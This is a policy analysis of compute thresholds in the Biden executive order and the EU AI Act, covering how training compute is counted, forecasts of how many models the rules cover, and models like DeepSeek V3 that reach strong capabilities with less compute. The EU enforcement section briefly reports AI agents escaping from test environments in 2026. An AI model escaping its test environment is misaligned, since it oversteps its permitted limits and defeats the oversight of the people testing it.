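On 26 January 2024, just inside the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The public does not know what they reported. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence.

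The closest thing to a published result is the department's estimate, in its September 2024 proposal, that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is oddly wide given that the department had surveyed the industry seven months earlier, though the department may have been vague on purpose. It also wrote in the proposal that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

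The proposed rule would have turned the survey into a regular duty and adjusted some of the thresholds:

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s, in one data centre | Over 300 Gbit/s, with no single-site condition |
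| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume it, so two people could have disagreed about whether the same building met the order's threshold. The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

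A company planning a run above the threshold would have notified the department by email and then had 30 days to answer its questions. After that, it would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across the industry. If 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, a trivial amount of work for a company spending $100 million on a training run.

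### The customer-identity rule for cloud providers

Foreign developers can rent American chips without owning any, and Fist estimated that American companies had at least 70% of the world market for rented computing. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose a second set of rules, under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, verify their customers' identities, and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses customers logged in from.

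These rules relied on a different legal power, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, described the threat as continuing. The department published its proposal in January 2024.

Fist noticed a loophole in the order's interim conditions. The cloud provider had to report a run only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A customer could avoid a report by renting a slightly smaller cluster for longer. At 30% utilisation, a cluster 10% below the threshold would need only about four extra days to finish the same run.

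### Revocation and what survived

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before the department had issued a final version of either rule. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. An order from that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers to it.

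The federal reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, but another president could send companies a similar survey under the Defense Production Act for as long as Congress keeps the act in force. The revocation also left Executive Order 13984 in place. Trump had issued that order on the last full day of his first term to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

The 10^26 threshold has lasted better than the rest of the order. By July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny", and California and New York later wrote it into law. A federal executive order of June 2026 instead uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as frontier models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

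The order provides little evidence about whether compute thresholds work. Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported to have used more than 10^26 operations in training by July 2024, and ABC News knew of no publicly available one that September, though companies had probably begun building some. The government may have learned useful things about the companies' plans, but the order ended at about the time the models it was designed for were due.

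### The case for a first filter

Most of the general arguments about compute thresholds date from 2023 and 2024, when the order was in force and pretraining still accounted for nearly all training compute. Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for thresholds. Their main practical points were that developers can estimate compute with little effort before training starts and that a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

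Heim and Koessler estimate that, at optimistic chip rental prices, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25, the EU's threshold, costs about $7 million. These costs keep small developers below the thresholds, but that protection will weaken over time, since the amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years.

They also argue that compute is hard to cheat on. A developer can train a model to do badly on one particular test with little loss, but cutting compute to stay below a threshold will usually produce a worse model. But Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that a threshold might lead companies to look for ways to get similar performance from less compute, especially if reporting threatened their trade secrets. Both could be right, because cutting compute makes a model worse unless better training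 methods make up for it.

In a second stage of the filter, test results would determine which safeguards a developer needed. A developer might have to take some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, but could drop them if the tests found no serious danger. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a platform doesn't become dangerous at exactly that number.

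*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches nearly the same conclusion, calling a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and adds that there must be a way to update it. The article also suggests that compute could be used outside regulation, with courts considering the size of a training run when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm.

By these standards, the order was a fairly good use of compute. It asked companies for information and let them decide whether to run safety tests, though Heim and Koessler expected that few would want to tell the government they had run none.

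### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique in July 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. ABC News quotes her as finding "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk and calling existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that developers were already doing more with smaller models, and that a product with a huge number of users could do more harm than a larger model that few people used.

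Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws that used them. Neither the order nor the EU's AI Act treated compute as a final measure of risk, and both provided for updates. Heim and Koessler accepted that improving algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, but they expected this to happen gradually, giving regulators time to respond.

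This answers the criticism that thresholds lack a scientific basis, at least for a reporting rule, which needs only a rough correlation. It is less convincing on the speed of change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, by the time Trump revoked the order, a developer could have matched a 10^26 model of October 2023 with about 3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The top of that range exceeds the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds. Some harmless models above the threshold are tolerable, because the second stage will clear them, but a dangerous model below it never reaches that stage. Later evidence on efficiency has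 strengthened this objection.

The case for the biology threshold was even weaker. Fist thought it made sense to cover specialised models, because researchers had shown that a system built to find medicines could be made to look for poisons. Heim and Koessler were unsure, because scaling laws for biological models were not well established and the quality of the data mattered more. Specialised biological tools also needed about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them could cover a large number of laboratories.

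Other critics objected to any limit on computation. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". The order would have required the developer of such a model only to file reports. His objection is stronger against rules restricting large training runs, which he feared would follow. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, conceded that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

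Defenders agreed that governments should update their thresholds, but saw reasons both to lower and to raise them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it automatically as models improved on standard tests, much as some laws adjust monetary amounts for inflation. Cheaper computing and evidence that existing models are safe are reasons to raise it, so that officials do not end up supervising many harmless models. The order left the choice to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department proposed in September 2024 to keep the threshold at 10^26.

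## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its main compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and crossing it brings much heavier duties. A company that offers in the EU a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no chapter on such models. The member states and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026.

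### How the Act classifies a model

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Systemic risks are risks specific to such capabilities that could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

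Article 52 sets the procedure. It works as follows, on the reading in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

1. Before the main pretraining run, the provider estimates the model's total training compute. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it arrived at it.
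2. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps counting during training and after release, because any further training it does adds to the total. Once it knows that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, it has two weeks to notify.
3. In its notification, the provider may argue that this particular model does not present systemic risks.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Before a rejection, it has to show the provider a draft and hear its response.

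A provider can support its argument with benchmark scores, or with forecast scores if the model is unfinished. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to keep managing. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells it that the argument has been accepted, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

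The Commission's standard for "high-impact" capabilities rises as the best models improve. Officials will also consider how far a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. So the provider of a model just over the threshold should find it easier to win an exemption each year, even if the threshold itself never changes.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include a model's size, benchmark results and reach, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from Hugging Face. On reach, the annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after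 six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. If a provider fails to give the Commission a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add other indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary to account for technological developments".

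In principle, the Act answers several objections to compute thresholds. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a dangerous model below the threshold or change the threshold without a new law. But the presumption applies automatically, and correcting it always requires the Commission to act.

### Which models are general-purpose

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Whether a model meets this definition is hard for a small company to check, so the Commission added a second, lower compute figure. It will normally regard a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

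The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. It had first proposed 10^22, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. After a consultation, the Commission dropped several smaller models from its reference examples because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

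The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is broadly capable. The Stack reported that by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the 10^23 threshold and 126 more that might.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them needs a good reason.

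### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule of counting whatever contributed to a model's capabilities works out as follows:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and all later training by the same provider | Safety tests and failed experiments |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
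| Training the existing models that a developer merges into a new one | Training a larger "teacher" model |
| | Training a separate model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning |

Attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning should presumably count too, since they resemble private synthetic data, but the guidelines don't list them as an example. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

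The exception for teacher models could let a developer train a very large model, keep it in-house and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model might be nearly as good, and the Commission would then have to use its power to designate it.

Providers may use either of the usual estimation methods. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a model honestly estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions, but nobody outside the company routinely checks them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, like the United States and Britain, relies on figures that developers report and has no independent technical means of verifying them.

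One of the Commission's own examples shows how the count works. It concerns an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer disclosed 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23, apparently because it cut off the last digits instead of rounding. The utilisation figure is a guess, but at 35% the total would be 4.6 × 10^23. Both totals are above the threshold for general-purpose models and far below the one for systemic risk. To reach 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation, the developer would have needed about 5.6 million chip-hours, or two weeks on a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

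### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result, so the European Commission introduced another compute threshold. Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

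For the model in the example above, a third is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $150,000 at the optimistic rental prices that Heim and Koessler used. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $9 million. The Commission chose a relative figure because training a bigger model on the same extra data takes proportionally more compute, so a fixed figure would have covered small changes to large models but not large changes to small ones.

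If the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. For other models, the new provider only has to document its changes and the data it used for them. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, since many developers keep this secret. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the largest models, this is far less than a third of the original compute. For Grok 4, that third is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, fifty times the fallback figure. So a modifier of Grok 4 with no information about its compute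 could take on the full duties after doing a fiftieth as much training as one that knows the total.

The larger problem is that the rule measures the size of a change, and even a small change can be dangerous. Someone can train away a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, using far less compute than the threshold of a third of the original amount. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should foresee small modifications and plan for them. This is sensible, but it makes a company that releases an open-weight model responsible for changes it cannot control.

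### Duties and penalties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must also give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence only have to meet the copyright and summary requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

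Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, with no exception for open-source releases:

- to evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including red-team tests;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life;
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

The simplest way to show compliance is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with more specific measures. A provider that prefers its own methods has to explain why they are adequate and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Formal technical standards would offer stronger legal protection, because a company that met them would be presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to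 the European Parliament.

These duties go well beyond the reports that Biden's order required, but a provider does not need approval before releasing a model. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials can evaluate models even before release.

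### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties, so it evidently has a working list of these providers. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

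More than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received a request, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The Commission has not published the full list. The number of notifications it has received does not seem to be public, nor does any designation of a model below the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the power to designate works in practice.

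The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously spoken of recalls in connection with specific incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the scientific panel that can raise alerts had a chair and a vice-chair.

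Those incidents exposed uncertainty about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu argues that a model that breaks out during internal testing may therefore fall outside the Act, however much compute went into it.

The European Commission reads the law more broadly. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run, and the duty to manage systemic risks covers all of it. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if the provider uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU therefore probably has duties while training it. It is much less clear what applies to a model that the company keeps for its own research, and the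 courts may have to decide.

### How many models are above the threshold

By the end of 2023, when negotiators had just agreed on the Act, four notable models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI counted 24 a year later and 30 in mid-April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites these figures and forecasts how the number will grow.

Their forecast starts from the world's total AI compute and divides it up:

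1. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training models that developers release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. They assume that the largest training run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute. The smaller its share, the more room there is for other models of similar size.
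4. They spread the training compute across models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Typically, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of it, and models in the next tenfold band about 9%.
5. A program then draws models at random in each band until they have used up its compute. It repeats the whole exercise 1,000 times with different assumptions.

In 2023, for example, about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP went to models that each took between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25. That was enough for two models at the top of the band or 24 at the bottom, which partly explains why the forecasts have such wide ranges. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets:

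| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP at year end | Total above 10^26 FLOP at year end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median total rises by 32 models in 2026 and by 48 in 2028, so the AI Office would have more new models to supervise each year.

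Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which makes the test less convincing. Because the database covers only notable models, the median forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

The number of models the Act actually covers could differ for other reasons. Some Chinese models never reach the EU market, and companies that heavily modify models could add to the total. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models, but the Commission decided three months later that they could.

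Epoch AI's latest count that can be compared directly with the forecast is the April 2025 figure of 30 models, six of which had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 and would be about 90 now. Both totals are well within the predicted ranges, though two months is a short period to extrapolate from.

Secondary reports from 2026 give totals as different as 12 and "more than 30" for models above the threshold. Twelve cannot be the number ever released, because more than 12 had been released by the end of 2024. It might refer to companies, or to models already subject to the full duties. "More than 30" is true but probably well out of date, and it is easy to confuse with the number of providers that received information requests. The AI Office is best placed to settle the count, since providers have to notify it of these models.

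### A threshold that moves with the frontier

The last column of the table shows an alternative to a fixed threshold, which is to cover every model within a certain distance of the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's illustration, the regulator records the training compute of the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies extra requirements to any new model that uses at least a tenth as much. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify, with almost no growth through 2028. With a cutoff of about a third, they forecast 6 to 8.

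An agency with a fixed staff could plan for such a steady workload much more easily. A relative threshold would also suit the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, five times the present figure and slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

As Kumar and Manning acknowledge, whether this is an improvement depends on what makes a model risky. Concentrating on the models nearest the frontier makes sense if the main worry is new capabilities that nobody has studied. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one.

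A regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, but developers increasingly don't disclose this. One enormous run could release most other companies from their duties. Training a large model can also take longer than three months, so a developer might start a run without knowing which rules would apply when it ends.

### Proposals to change the number

The Commission does not appear to have proposed a new threshold. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and law enforcement. The summary in *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to the compute figures.

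The study by Erben and colleagues is the closest thing to an official proposal. According to Ansari, it recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, but it is outside advice and does not commit the Commission. The Act has no formula or timetable for updating the threshold.

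On the median forecasts, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 24 models at the end of 2026 instead of 77. The total would reach 81 two years later, so a single tenfold increase would give the AI Office about two years before it had as many models to oversee. The higher threshold would also exempt more of the capable models that developers can now train with less compute, and the Commission would have to find and designate those one at a time.

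The Commission has kept the option of relying less on compute. It may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose, and the Act allows it to add benchmarks to the test for systemic risk. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office gave its advisory forum an overview of technical developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Any of these could support a better test than a count of operations, but a provider cannot measure them before training begins, when the Act first requires it to decide whether to notify.

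## Capable models trained on less compute, from DeepSeek to Claude

A law that selects models by training compute works best when the most capable models took the most compute to train. That was roughly true in 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model and, by outside estimates, the largest training run. Since the end of 2024, several developers have released leading models that took less training compute than weaker ones. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the level at which the state laws in California and New York apply.

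### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its technical report gives a training total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle long texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that comes to about eight weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

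V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. That percentage is ordinary, so the published numbers are consistent with each other. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took more than eleven times as much compute and did worse than V3 on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

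V3 was therefore well below both the EU's threshold and the one in Biden's order. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US investment rule that also uses compute thresholds. Since January 2025, the Treasury has banned certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and required investors to notify it of certain others above 10^23. On training compute alone, an investment in V3 would have needed only a notification.

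The $5.6 million was the rental price of one successful run, though many people took it to be what DeepSeek had spent to catch up with American companies. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and it also excludes salaries. DeepSeek saved money by doing fewer operations. Its price per operation was not especially low, since the run's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $2.3 million at the optimistic prices that Heim and Koessler used.

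R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with a large amount of added reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind. The article puts the compute for this at a fifth of V3's pretraining, close to the share that Erben and colleagues cite for R1. DeepSeek's figures, published in *Nature* in September 2025, imply a much smaller share. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the hours spent on pretraining. The total for R1, including R1-Zero and the generation of training examples, was 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when a model is generating text, so the share of operations was probably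 even smaller.

### Smaller final runs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how, until 2025, each main GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

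GPT-4.5 had shown the limits of making the pretrained model bigger. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 also scored below o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had built on a weaker pretrained model. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 149, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's disclosures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

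The estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also expected final runs to grow again once OpenAI had worked out how to use more post-training productively.

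On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years and that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. According to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish later clarified that this included reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025.

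The statement is weaker than it may sound, because neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a figure for any particular model, and "most" includes small models such as Claude Haiku. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, and guessed that Opus 5.5 had probably used more than that too. If Anthropic trained some of these models on the outputs of a larger one, its totals may also leave out the compute used to train that larger model. The statement does establish that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below 10^26. However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's totals, and the statement supports the company's own policy position. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had been calling since June for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25.

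Kaplan also predicted that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing restrained the speed of its internal research.

### Better algorithms and data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says "algorithmic progress" is probably a slightly misleading name for gains in algorithmic efficiency, because better data can have the same effect as better algorithms.

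Some of the gains came from a few large changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, identifies the switch in 2017 and 2018 from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Another was the 2022 Chinchilla result on balancing model size and data. Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 brought further savings. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as transformers trained on more than six times as many tokens.

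The efficiency gained from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A rate of progress measured among large runs may therefore exaggerate what a group with a small cluster has gained. The legal thresholds are set at the scale of large runs, where scale-dependent improvements help most.

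### Reinforcement learning

A unit of compute can improve some abilities much more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Epoch believes was built from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer.

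Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. This is a problem for any law that adds up operations without regard to the training stage, because two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability if one developer put more of its compute into reinforcement learning.

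In 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used for reinforcement learning had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace could not last, because a single tenfold increase would take reinforcement learning from a tenth of pretraining compute to the same level, and after that it could grow only as fast as developers could find more chips. If reinforcement learning comes to use more compute than pretraining, total training compute will rise and more models will cross the thresholds, provided that regulators count it. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the compute used for reward models, the separate models that score the attempts, since building a good one can require generating millions of answers. The EU leaves reward models out.

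### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the strict form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. DistilBERT, an early example, had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the teacher's training compute. More loosely, the term covers training a model on text that another model has written.

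According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company used R1 to generate most of a set of about 800,000 worked examples and trained smaller models on them. One of these, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, then scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same model, it scored only 47%. Training on R1's examples also took less compute than reinforcement learning.

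The total compute behind a distilled model includes training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs, but Epoch AI notes that current rules typically count only the student's training. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which Biden's order left out. This can be a large amount. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covers models distilled from a model above its threshold, while California's law does not address them.

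Excluding the teacher's training compute from the student's total is defensible, since otherwise a small model could face the same duties as a frontier model just because its developer had used a good teacher. But a regulator concerned about danger would care about what the student can do, however little compute its own training took. Distillation does still require someone to have trained the teacher first.

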